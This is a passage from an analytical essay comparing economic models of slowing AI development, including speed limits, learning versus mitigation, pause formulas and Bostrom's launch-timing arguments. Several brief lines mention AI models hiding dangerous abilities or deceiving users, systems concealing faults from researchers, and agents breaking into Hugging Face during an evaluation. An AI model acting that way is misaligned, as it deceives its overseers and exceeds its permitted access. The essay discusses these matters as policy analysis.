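Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that the regulator sees the same evidence as everyone else. In practice, an AI company learns about its models first and may have little reason to report what it finds. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a policy that works even if the regulator has no idea what the company will learn or how quickly.

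They fear "weak optimism" most. Suppose a technology has probability p of being harmful. A company gains 1 from developing it further if it is harmless and loses 1 if it is harmful, so it continues as long as p is below 0.5. Society also gains 1 but would lose 4, so it would want to stop at any p above 0.2. If a few rounds of development pass without harm, the company may have good reason to think that p is 0.4 and continue, although society would stop if it knew the same facts. This could easily happen with rare, extreme harms, because a technology that might one day cause a pandemic looks perfectly safe before then.

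A tax on each unit of development does not reliably solve the problem. It makes the company demand better news before continuing, but the news may be just good enough to meet that higher bar. Under a wide range of policies without a hard limit, there is no bound on how badly society can fare in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a hard quota on development with a fixed fee for taking part. Below the quota, the company pays nothing extra for further development, so the policy gives it no reason to ignore bad news or stop too soon. If the regulator is also learning, she raises or lowers the quota as her beliefs change.

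In that paper, information comes mainly from development, whereas in the June 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo it comes from both scale and time. People know at least as much at a larger scale or a later date, and some facts take both to learn, such as a side effect that might appear only after many people have used a technology for years. The company can never scale back down. It is less cautious than society, either because others bear part of the harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains.

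The adaptive speed limit lets the company scale up to each period's cap for free and forbids it to go further. The cap never falls, and it depends only on what the regulator has learned so far from the scale reached and the time elapsed.

The regulator finds the right caps by asking how she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She might let development continue until a particular warning sign appears, hold it there for a year and then decide again. If the news is bad, she keeps the cap where it is, but the cap cannot undo what the company has already done.

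### What the two theorems say

The regulator does not know how a company learns or exactly how much it cares about harm. A policy's worst case is how badly society would fare under the least favourable combination of the two. According to Theorem 1, no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

To see why, suppose the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better for society than the regulator choosing the path herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees this much. A company that scales up to the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen, and one that stays below it must have bad news or expect that it may get some. Since the company cares less about harm than society does, any reason good enough for it to hold back is an even better reason for society to want it to. Any extra knowledge the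 company has can therefore only help.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a company's reasons for holding back are always reasons for society too. A real company might also slow down because it has run out of money, and society would then lose a benefit without avoiding any harm. The regulator also has to know how much good or harm the technology would do at each scale. A policy with the best worst case is not necessarily the best on average, so a regulator with a fair idea of how companies learn might do better with a different policy.

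Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will stick to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if she never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case she still considers possible, and better in at least one. Companies can expect her to abandon a policy that lacks this property. They might scale up or hold back just to influence what she does next, or reach a scale at which she no longer has reason to enforce the original rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for technologies with a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case guarantee over both learning and preferences.

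The proof rules out the alternatives by showing that the regulator would later want to change them. Any policy with this guarantee has to use the same caps and let companies reach them without a penalty overall, but it could still add payments along the way. Suppose the regulator takes a deposit and returns it only if a company scales up to the cap. A company that learns of a danger halfway might continue just to get its money back. Once the regulator sees this risk, she does better by removing the reward for continuing, because the company can then stop early. Removing every such reward leaves a plain speed limit.

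Neither theorem establishes how slow AI development should be. If the regulator's own evidence were reassuring enough, the caps could be too high to slow anyone down. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this possibility and write that "perhaps we are still some distance from warranting any policy action". They also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their theorems support a speed limit as the form regulation should take, but they don't show that companies are moving too fast today.

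### A decision that can still change

In all three models, slowing down is worthwhile because later decisions can take into account what people have learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner keeps the most dangerous sectors on the old technology until she is confident enough to let them switch. Gans's planner withdraws AI if it proves harmful, or at least stops adopting more of it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, holding back now keeps open the option of halting later.

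Without such a decision, waiting has no option value. In the earlier two-year example, waiting is worth 8 because society rejects the technology if it turns out to be harmful. If companies would adopt it in the second year regardless of the news, waiting would be worth only 2, half as much as adopting at once. According to earlier work cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, can limit the losses and faces a meaningful choice when the time comes.

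Slowing AI in order to learn requires someone with the authority to say no after the evidence arrives. A pause that ends automatically on a fixed date gives no one that authority, even if researchers make an alarming discovery the day before. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days comes closer, because a regulator could extend it.

The evidence also has to be relevant to the decision, and people can be unsure about more than whether AI is harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the danger as given and treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. A regulator in that position wants to know how much protection another month of research would add, and she would learn very little about that from years without a disaster.

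## How slowing to reduce harm differs from slowing to learn

In the economic models of learning, a technology is harmful or harmless from the start, and waiting only shows which. But people who want to buy time for laws or safety research think a harmful technology can be made safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this possibility out of most of *Technology Speed Limits* to study learning by itself, and add it in two paragraphs near the end.

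### A technology that can become safe

They let a harmful technology turn safe at a rate λ(l, t), where l is its scale and t is the date. If λ is 0.5 a year, a harmful technology takes two years on average to become safe, and has a 39% chance of doing so within the first year. As long as nobody gets any news, p, the probability that the technology is harmful, falls according to

dp/dt = −λ(l, t) p

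If λ stays constant, t years of waiting multiply p by e^(−λt), so p halves every year when λ is about 0.69.

In this very simple picture of mitigation, the technology changes all at once from harmful to safe, so there are no safeguards that work only some of the time. It also never changes back, although in practice a legislature can repeal a law, and a more capable model may get around a safeguard that worked on its predecessor.

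Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that λ stays the same or falls as scale rises, because harms are harder to mitigate when a technology operates at a large scale. They give no evidence for this, but it is plausible for deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove once in use, even if they clearly harm learning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that many risks are harder to respond to once AI systems spread, partly because a leaked system can keep becoming more capable.

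The assumption is more doubtful for development. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that the bottlenecks that limit safety mechanisms also limit attempts to mitigate the risks of advanced AI, and that a minor lapse in mitigation can do devastating damage when AI is more powerful. That is a good reason to expect bigger harms from more capable systems, but bigger harms do not necessarily take longer to fix. Some people believe λ rises with capability, because stronger models are better subjects and tools for safety research.

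Even if λ is the same at every scale, faster development leaves less time for repairs at each step. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year and companies reach a new level of capability every year. A known flaw then has a 39% chance of being fixed before the next level arrives. If companies reach a new level every three months, the chance falls to 12%. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* calls this kind of delay "adaptation lag" and expects it to become much more severe if AI development keeps accelerating.

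### Do the theorems still hold?

Koh and Sanguanmoo say that both of their theorems, on the worst case and on time-consistency, still hold with the change if the regulator allows for possible repairs when she sets the caps.

The paper says its model can include mitigation "without difficulty", but its appendix proves the two theorems only for a technology whose harmfulness never changes.

The missing proof matters because the original one relies on a company staying below the cap only because it has bad news or expects that it might get some. Once mitigation is possible, a company may also hold back to improve the chance that the technology becomes safe, and it may care about this more than society does. The model allows for such companies because it includes those that receive an outsized share of the gains.

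In a two-year example with no discounting, a technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. A small trial gives society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 a year if it is harmful. With full use, the yearly benefit is 10 and the yearly loss is 30. Nobody can reduce use once it has begun, and everyone learns at the start of the second year whether the technology is safe. A harmful technology has a 10% chance of becoming safe by the second year if nobody uses it in the first, and no chance otherwise.

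Society does best by starting with a trial, which is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 in the first year and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 in the second, for a total of 8.4. Waiting is worth 0.82 × 10 = 8.2, and full use from the start is worth only 4. The regulator therefore caps the first year at the level of the trial. If a company has the same payoffs as society, except that it gains 40 instead of 10 from full use of a safe technology, a trial is worth 32.4 to the company and waiting is worth 32.8. The company therefore waits, and society gets 8.2 instead of 8.4. A rule that made the company follow the regulator's path exactly would have guaranteed 8.4, so the speed limit does not give the best worst-case outcome here.

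The loss is small, and a speed limit might still be sensible, but the claim seems to need an extra condition. It may well hold if mitigation is equally fast at every scale, because a company then gains no extra safety by holding back. It may also hold if companies differ from society only in bearing less of the harm, because they then never gain more from a repair than society would.

### One launch, several kinds of delay

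The difference between the two reasons for slowing is easier to see in an example without a company. Suppose society can launch a technology once. The launch gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful, and the probability of harm, p, is 0.2. Each year of delay multiplies the value of the launch by 0.95. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The table shows the value of waiting a year first, depending on what happens in that year and whether society can still call off the launch at the end of it.

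| What happens during the year | Society can call off the launch | Society cannot call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| There is a 50% chance that the truth comes out | 4.75 | 1.9 |
| Repairs halve p, but nobody sees the result | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| A safeguard cuts the loss from 30 to 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

If society learns whether the technology is safe, it launches it only if it is safe, which is worth 8 on average. If society doesn't find out, launching is worth 2, as before. The average of the two is 5, or 4.75 after accounting for the delay. Learning the truth adds no value if society would launch regardless.

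Repairs are worth the same in both columns. They lower p to 0.1, which makes the launch worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, or 5.7 after the delay. Society would then launch even if it could refuse, so the option to refuse adds no value. The last row shows that mitigation can also make the harm smaller without changing p, the probability that the technology is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo's λ covers only the first kind of mitigation, in which the technology itself becomes safe.

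Both kinds of year can achieve far less than these and still be worth the delay. A year of learning needs only a 1.8% chance of revealing the truth, and a year of repairs needs only to lower p from 20% to about 19.7%. These thresholds are low because the example sets the loss from waiting at only 5% a year. If delay also held back cures for diseases, or let a rival catch up, the year would have to achieve more.

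### Why learning does not lower the risk on average

Learning changes what people believe, but they cannot expect it to make them less worried on average. In the example, there is a 10% chance that society finds out during the year that the technology is harmful, a 40% chance that it finds out the technology is safe and a 50% chance of no news. The average value of p at the end is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, the same as at the start. If people could predict that the news would reassure them, they would already have reason to be less worried today. Koh and Sanguanmoo use a version of this rule in their proof.

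Mitigation does lower the average. After a year of repairs, p is 0.1, and anyone who knew how well the repairs would work could have predicted this.

This is easy to confuse with the fall in p during a quiet period. As in Gans's model, a quiet year lowers p from 20% to 11% if a harmful technology would have revealed itself half of the time. The repairs lower p only slightly more, but in the quiet year nobody has fixed anything, so if the technology had a dangerous flaw at the start, it still has it. The fall in p comes from evidence that the flaw was probably never there, and it is balanced by the 10% chance that the year would have revealed a flaw and raised p to 100%.

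One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that nobody had been watching. A quiet year would then have provided no evidence, so p would have stayed at 20%, but a repair would still have made the technology safer.

Both can happen at once. Let h be the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes a visible disaster, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. While there has been no disaster, p then falls according to

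dp/dt = −h p (1 − p) − λ p

The first term represents the effect of evidence, and the second represents the effect of mitigation. If everyone is certain that the technology is harmful, p is 1 and the first term is zero, so no number of years without observed harm would change their minds. The second term is −λ, so mitigation is still as effective as before.

*Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (2010) studies a similar problem. A process changes its behaviour at a random moment that nobody sees directly, and an observer uses noisy data to decide when to react. A regulator who wants to know whether a technology has become safe faces the same problem, but her speed limit may also affect when the change happens.

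The distinction affects what people can conclude from the years since the 2023 pause letter. Koh and Sanguanmoo count the lack of significant harm in that time against the letter. The lack of harm is a legitimate reason to lower p, at least for systems like the ones people have used, but it does not show that the auditors, liability rules and safety methods the letter asked for now exist.

Mitigation can also be why a period passes without harm. Suppose a company's filters block every attempt to use its model for a cyberattack. A regulator sees a year without attacks, concludes that the model is harmless and lets the company remove the filters. But her evidence only covered the model with its filters.

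### A risk that everyone already knows about

In the launch example with p = 1, society is already certain that the technology is harmful and should not be launched, so learning by itself is worth nothing, but mitigation can still be worth a lot. The table shows the value today of planning to launch after a given number of years if repairs halve p each year.

| Years of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
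|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p at launch | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Value of the plan | −30 | −9.5 | 0 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.8 |

The best wait is six years. If people are willing to wait that long and the repairs work, a technology that would be a disaster today is worth about 6.9.

Some of the harms that people want to prepare for, such as the hacking of hospitals, are not just speculative, though critics who say that the dangers of AI are still speculative have a point about some others.

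Even when a technology's risks are known, limited deployment can be the best choice, according to research by economists including Charles Jones that Koh and Sanguanmoo mention in a footnote. Acemoglu and Lensman describe an earlier model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk rises with consumption until enough research money moves into mitigation to bring it down.

The opposite case is a danger that nobody can repair, where only learning gives a reason to wait.

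The table also shows that mitigation doesn't need the power to call off the launch if the delay is long enough, but does need it if the delay is too short. If a one-year pause ended automatically, the technology would launch with a 50% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss would be 9.5. If society could call off the launch, it would lose nothing. A regulator who cannot stop a launch therefore has to be fairly sure in advance how long the repairs will take, and her estimate could be wrong.

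### When the slowdown should end

If society waits in order to learn, it should stop waiting once it has its answer. In the example with p = 0.2 and a 50% chance each year of learning whether the technology is harmful, the best plan is to wait until society finds out. This takes two years on average but could take one or six, so a law can't set the date in advance. There is a 20% chance that the technology turns out to be harmful, in which case society never launches it. The whole plan is worth about 7.2.

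With mitigation, society should stop when another year of repairs would save less than the delay costs. If repairs halve p each year, another year is worth waiting for as long as

0.95 × (10 − 20p) > 10 − 40p

The left side is the value of launching next year, and the right side is the value of launching now. The condition holds when p is above about 2.4%. If p starts at 20%, society would wait four years, launch when p has fallen to 1.25%, and get a value of about 7.7. A regulator who knew λ could announce the launch date today.

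Launching would do more good than harm on average once p is below 25%, but society would gain more by waiting until p falls to 2.4%. So a person can believe that AI will probably do far more good than harm and still want to slow it down, as many who signed the July letter seem to. That person couldn't consistently insist on zero risk, though, because beyond a certain point the benefits lost by waiting another year outweigh the harm prevented.

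This stopping point depends heavily on how fast the repairs are. If they lower p by only a tenth each year, waiting another year is worthwhile only while p is above 8.6%. Starting from 20%, society would wait eight years instead of four, but still launch with a much higher risk and get only 4.3.

In practice nobody knows λ, so any date a regulator announced today would be a guess. She could do better by watching whether the safeguards arrive. That requires learning about the progress of the safeguards, not about whether AI is dangerous.

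### What would count as success

Suppose a two-year slowdown ends with experts more worried about AI than before, because they found that models hide dangerous abilities more often than anyone thought. The slowdown succeeded as a way to learn, since society has avoided, or can still avoid, a launch it would have regretted. But it has achieved no mitigation so far, because the models are just as dangerous as they were.

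If researchers conclude that a feared ability does not exist, that is valuable to know and development can go faster, but there is still no safeguard against any other danger. So surveys of how worried experts are would be a poor measure of whether a slowdown made AI safer. It would be better to check the safeguards themselves: whether a law is in force, whether an agency has staff who can do an audit, and whether a method for controlling models still works when someone tries hard to defeat it.

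Learning is in one way easier to judge than repair, because people know when they have found something out, whereas a repair can work without anybody noticing. In the launch example, repairs lower p from 20% to 10%, but a society that launches a safe technology cannot tell whether the repairs made the technology safe or it was safe all along. This makes it hard to reward the people who did the repairs, or to persuade anyone afterwards that the delay was worthwhile.

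### If nobody does the work

The function λ(l, t) does not include the number of safety researchers, a regulator's budget or a parliament's attention. If nobody does any work, λ should be zero. Then p stays at 20%, and the value of the four-year wait falls from 7.7 to 1.6, less than the value of launching at once.

A speed limit can change how hard people work. If the dependence on the date is read as a forecast of that effort, the forecast has to be right for every speed limit the regulator might choose. A company that cannot build its next model for a year might move its engineers to safety research, but a parliament might put off a bill because the danger now seems further away. A regulator who slows development because she expects fast repairs could find that the slowdown delays them.

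If society does nothing with the extra time, slowing to learn loses somewhat less of its value than slowing to reduce harm does. Some harms of a product already in use will come to light even if nobody is looking for them. But this evidence comes slowly, and only after the harm has happened.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of safety research. Gan writes that the safety yield, the protection added by a month of safety research, "is what makes a month valuable". In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and protection grows faster if safety research gets a larger share. Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of progress needs no computing power of its own. That half could include what a lab learns by studying models its customers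 already use.

Gan's paper on risk ceilings gives a formula for the value of pausing capability research for a short time:

value of a month = m A − w

The pause lowers the risk if m A is greater than w, where A is the danger that still lies ahead, m is the rate at which research during the pause reduces it, and w is the danger of spending another month with existing models. In the launch example, waiting added no danger because the technology was not yet in use. Real companies would pause with powerful models already running, so waiting would add some.

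Gan applies this to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. These figures are the group's judgments, and many researchers would put the risk far lower. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a one-month pause at the start, calculated from Gan's formula, and the latest month in which a short pause still reduces the risk.

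| What the lab does during the pause | Chance of catastrophe | Latest useful pause |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its capability research computing to safety | 68.4% | month 16.7 |
| Keeps safety research at its usual share | 72.0% | month 15.9 |
| Uses all its computing power for customers | 73.6% | month 14.8 |
| Makes no progress on safety at all | 75.1% | never |

The formula assumes that the lab then follows its old path exactly, one month late. If so, how the lab uses the month makes a difference of almost seven percentage points. An idle month at the start adds little risk because the first model is not very dangerous. Near the end, it would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 86%.

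A permanent speed limit can also backfire. One of Gan's rules cuts the share of computing power for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, so that development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model and is no better protected.

In one odd exception, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even when nobody learns anything, if the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause. The extra computing power lets the lab pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. I would not put much weight on this result.

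It assumes that rushing through a stage is no more dangerous per step than going slowly. Gan warns that if this is wrong, a fast catch-up could add risk.

### Where the two reasons meet

Gan describes the lab in this model as learning, but the learning is a form of mitigation because the lab's findings make its later AI models less dangerous. In practice, safety research usually involves both learning and mitigation. A team that tests an AI model for a hidden ability to deceive users is learning, and if it finds the ability and retrains the model to remove it, it is also mitigating harm.

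The launch example can separate the value of finding a flaw from the value of fixing it. Suppose p is 0.2 and a year of testing would find the flaw in a harmful technology half of the time. If the team can only report the flaw, society calls off the launch whenever the team finds one, and the year is worth 4.75. If the team can also fix every flaw it finds, society launches in every case and the year is worth 5.7. Compared with an idle year, finding the flaw adds 2.85 and fixing it adds another 0.95.

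If society cannot call off the launch, a report alone is worth nothing, but a report followed by a repair is still worth the full 5.7. Information can therefore be valuable even when no one has the power to stop the technology, as long as someone can do something useful with it. That person may be an engineer with enough time to make the repair.

When the danger is very great, slowing to reduce harm and slowing to learn may each be of little use without the other. Suppose everyone knows that the technology is harmful. A year of learning is then worth nothing. A year of repairs that halves p is also worth nothing by itself, because a technology with a 50% chance of being harmful is still not worth launching. But if there is also a 50% chance of finding out whether the repairs worked, the year is worth about 2.4, because society can launch if it finds that they did. Tests that can show whether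 a safeguard works are therefore valuable even to people who have no doubt about the danger.

Laws depend on learning too. Acemoglu and Lensman begin their paper with the idea that a slower rollout might provide time to "identify danger areas and craft appropriate regulations". The dangers have to be identified first, because a legislature cannot ban a harmful use of AI that nobody has described. If it takes a year to identify a harm and two more to pass a law against it, a two-year pause that starts before the harm is identified will end before the law is ready. Some laws need less advance knowledge. Strict liability, for example, makes developers pay for harms the legislature never thought of, although a victim still has to notice the harm and prove in court what caused it.

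The assumption that λ never rises with scale may not hold, because some harms appear only when many people use a technology, as Gans argues about social media and education. Nobody can repair such a harm before it appears, so λ would be close to zero at first and would rise once many people used the technology. Slowing down at the beginning would then buy time before there was anything to fix.

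## The view that the time should be taken late

Some people accept that waiting can make AI safer but oppose slowing down now. They would rather slow down when dangerous systems are close or already built, because researchers could then study those systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 relies on the same idea.

The launch example, with its gain of 10, loss of 30 and p of 0.2, shows how much the timing could matter. Launching at once is worth 2. Suppose researchers who don't yet have the finished system can only cut p from 0.20 to 0.19 in a year. The launch is then worth 0.95 × (10 − 40 × 0.19) = 2.28. If they have the finished system and can halve p in a year, the launch is worth 0.95 × (10 − 40 × 0.10) = 5.7. The late year adds 3.7, about thirteen times the 0.28 that the early year adds.

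With these numbers, the early year isn't worth adding to the late one. Taking both would lower p to 0.095, but the plan would be worth only 5.6, because the extra safety doesn't make up for the extra delay. Someone confident of getting the late year can therefore see an early slowdown as a waste while agreeing that it would make AI slightly safer.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this view in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when to launch AI that could transform medicine and much else. He calls it AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence, without defining either term precisely. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

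Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. On that assumption, a year's delay would mean up to 62 million deaths that could have been prevented. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in a risky operation but will certainly die without one, and he rejects the comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

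In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. Launching now then gives people a longer life on average than never launching if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever p is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These limits are for a choice between now and never, so they don't rule out waiting. A patient who would accept a 90% risk of dying in surgery rather than go without it should still wait a month for a much better surgeon.

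### How long to wait

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce p at a steady rate, which is the mitigation rate λ. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The two effects balance when

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). People should wait while p is above this level and launch once it falls that far.

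If safety research cuts p by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when p reaches about 19%. That takes 8 months from a starting p of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. If research halves p every year, it is best to wait until p reaches 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years from 20% and 3.9 years from 50%. If research cuts p by only 1% a year, people should launch at once from either starting point, because too many of them would die before launching became much safer.

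These answers change a lot with the assumptions. The 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to zero, and if people are somewhat averse to risk as well, it rises to 1.1 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays by turning an average of 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5% chance of dying every year. The current rate is only about 0.8%, or 62 million deaths a year in a world population of about 8 billion, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With this lower rate, the risk level at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait grows from 8 months to roughly ten years. The correction matters less in his later models, which include other downsides of waiting.

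Delay would also be less harmful if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then involve no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does today.

### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

The advice to take the time late comes from a model in which λ changes. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop methods that may not carry over. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once they have the system, because they can then probe it under controlled conditions, build oversight into it and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress later slows as they run out of easy problems.

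The table shows one of his eight scenarios, in which p starts at 20%. The values of λ and of p at the end of each stage follow from his rates.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in p | λ | p at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 0.05 | 15.5% |
| First months with the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 1.20 | 10.8% |
| The next year | 1 year | 25% | 0.29 | 8.1% |
| The five years after that | 5 years | 5% | 0.05 | 6.3% |
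| From then on | no limit | 2% | 0.02 | keeps falling slowly |

One month of research just after the system arrives cuts p by the same proportion as almost two years of research before it. The best pause in this scenario lasts 9.4 months, by which time p is about 9.4%. If p starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

Bostrom also asks what to do if people could speed up development. The best plan is then to skip the first five years, build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes about four and a half years sooner, but p, the chance that it kills everyone, is 10.5% instead of 9.4%. The same plan is best when p starts at 50%, even though p is still 26% at launch.

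The case for waiting until late depends on the rates in the table, which are assumptions that Bostrom supports with plausible reasons but no measurements. If λ were 0.05 throughout, a month taken late would cut p no more than one taken early.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that λ never rises with scale, but Bostrom's argument requires it to rise over some range. Both can be right if λ rises as a system becomes more capable but falls as more people use it. The best time for repairs would then be when a system is fully developed but hardly anyone uses it, which is when Bostrom wants to pause. λ could fall again at very high capability if a system became good enough at hiding its faults from researchers.

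### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. If nobody acts on campaigners' warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to the campaigners.

Other dangers come from how governments carry out a pause. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Countries that agree to pause could cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Enforcement could require a system of control powerful enough to push society towards totalitarianism. The world would also spend longer exposed to dangers that better AI might reduce, and an overhang could make progress more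 explosive afterwards. A short pause could also become a permanent ban, and people would never get the benefits.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and he acknowledges that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. Most of the dangers he lists also apply to a late pause, so they are a better argument for keeping a pause short and simple than for pausing late.

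He is most comfortable with the leading developer pausing until a rival catches up, which needs no regulator. But he thinks any lead today is only "a small number of months", so the pauses of 9.4 months and 1.3 years in his own model would probably outlast it. A pause longer than the lead would need governments, and involving them would bring more of the dangers on his list. He sees some room for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

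### Leaving out future people

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, where several critics objected to its standpoint. Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive today want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He also disliked the comparison with surgery, because a patient's own preferences count there, while the paper's analysis seems to leave the decision to a social planner.

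Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting standpoint as the whole truth and was working out what one part of a more complex moral view would imply. He added that people's concern for their children favours a longer delay, but their concern for their parents favours a shorter one. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had set aside. This is a large concession, because people alive today have that wish, so there is reason to include it in an analysis of their interests.

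Another commenter, Oliver, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. Bostrom answered that real governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. For example, they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population. Oliver agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this was very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive today lives happily until they die.

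Oliver's last point is the important one, because even a modest concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. When p starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months without that concern. It rises to about 7 years if humanity's survival has an extra value, for the sake of later generations, equal to the total value of a successful launch for everyone alive today. If that extra value is ten times as large, the best wait is about 28 years.

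Those figures ignore every other threat to humanity. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is consistent with the difference between an 8-month wait and a 28-year one.

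Anyone who counts future people must also decide which people to count. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts an AI catastrophe with a giant asteroid, which would prevent any later civilisation from emerging. AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilisation, and a utilitarian who wants to delay AI has to explain why that future would be worth less than a human one. Bostrom leaves the moral status of digital minds out of his paper.

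### Laws cannot wait for the last few months

Parliaments can write a liability law or set up wage insurance without a finished superintelligence to study, but they can rarely finish either in nine months. This is a good reason to start this work early, but only sometimes a reason to slow AI early. A year of delay gives a parliament the same amount of time whether it comes before or after companies build the system. If companies could hold back a finished system for three years, a late pause would serve both lawmakers and safety researchers.

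However, a late pause may have to be short. Suppose a law takes three years, the dangerous system will be ready in one, and the leading company can hold it back for only six months. The system then launches after 18 months, with the law half finished. For the law to be in force by launch, companies would also have to take 18 months longer to develop the system.

A pause just before superintelligence suits economic policy even less, because it would come after much of the disruption to jobs. Bostrom models a single launch, though he notes that real deployment may be gradual. Weaker systems can displace workers long before superintelligence arrives, and rushing through the early stages would bring those systems into offices sooner.

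### Finding the right moment, and stopping there

Even when the time is meant for safety research, someone has to recognise when to take it. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. Suppose a regulator thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. A pass should raise her confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to 53%. Bostrom says such tests are better at picking out systems that are clearly terrible.

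A system may also be dangerous before the pause begins. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so slowing down just before deployment would have been too late to prevent it. And if having a powerful system in the laboratory makes the world more dangerous, a long pause becomes less attractive. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate doubles once the system exists, the best pause in the scenario above falls from 9.4 months to 3.6.

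Pressure to launch is likely to be strongest at the end. The company has already paid for the system, its rivals are close behind, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument about deaths will want the cures immediately. OpenAI didn't want an extended pause for Astra. Bostrom is more hopeful because he thinks company leaders and policymakers may by then focus more on making sound decisions about deployment, and that the date of a pause may be easier to choose than the date when the technology arrives. He also worries about the opposite failure, in which people keep deciding "not today" and never launch.

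In the launch example, adding the early year lowers the plan's value from 5.7 to 5.6 if the late pause is certain to happen, but raises it from 2 to 2.28 if the late pause never happens. The early year is therefore worth taking if there is more than about a 27% chance that the late pause will fail to happen, either because nobody recognises the moment or because nobody is willing to stop.

Late delay suits safety research better than it suits law or economic policy, but some safety research has to come early because researchers need to build their tests before they can run them on a finished system. Suppose the early year still cuts p only to 0.19, but prepares researchers to cut it by two thirds in the late year instead of by half. Taking both years is then worth 6.7, compared with 5.7 for the late year alone.

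## The case against slowing

Bostrom would pause at the end, but other critics oppose slowing AI at any stage, and some think going faster is safer.

### Growth pays for safety

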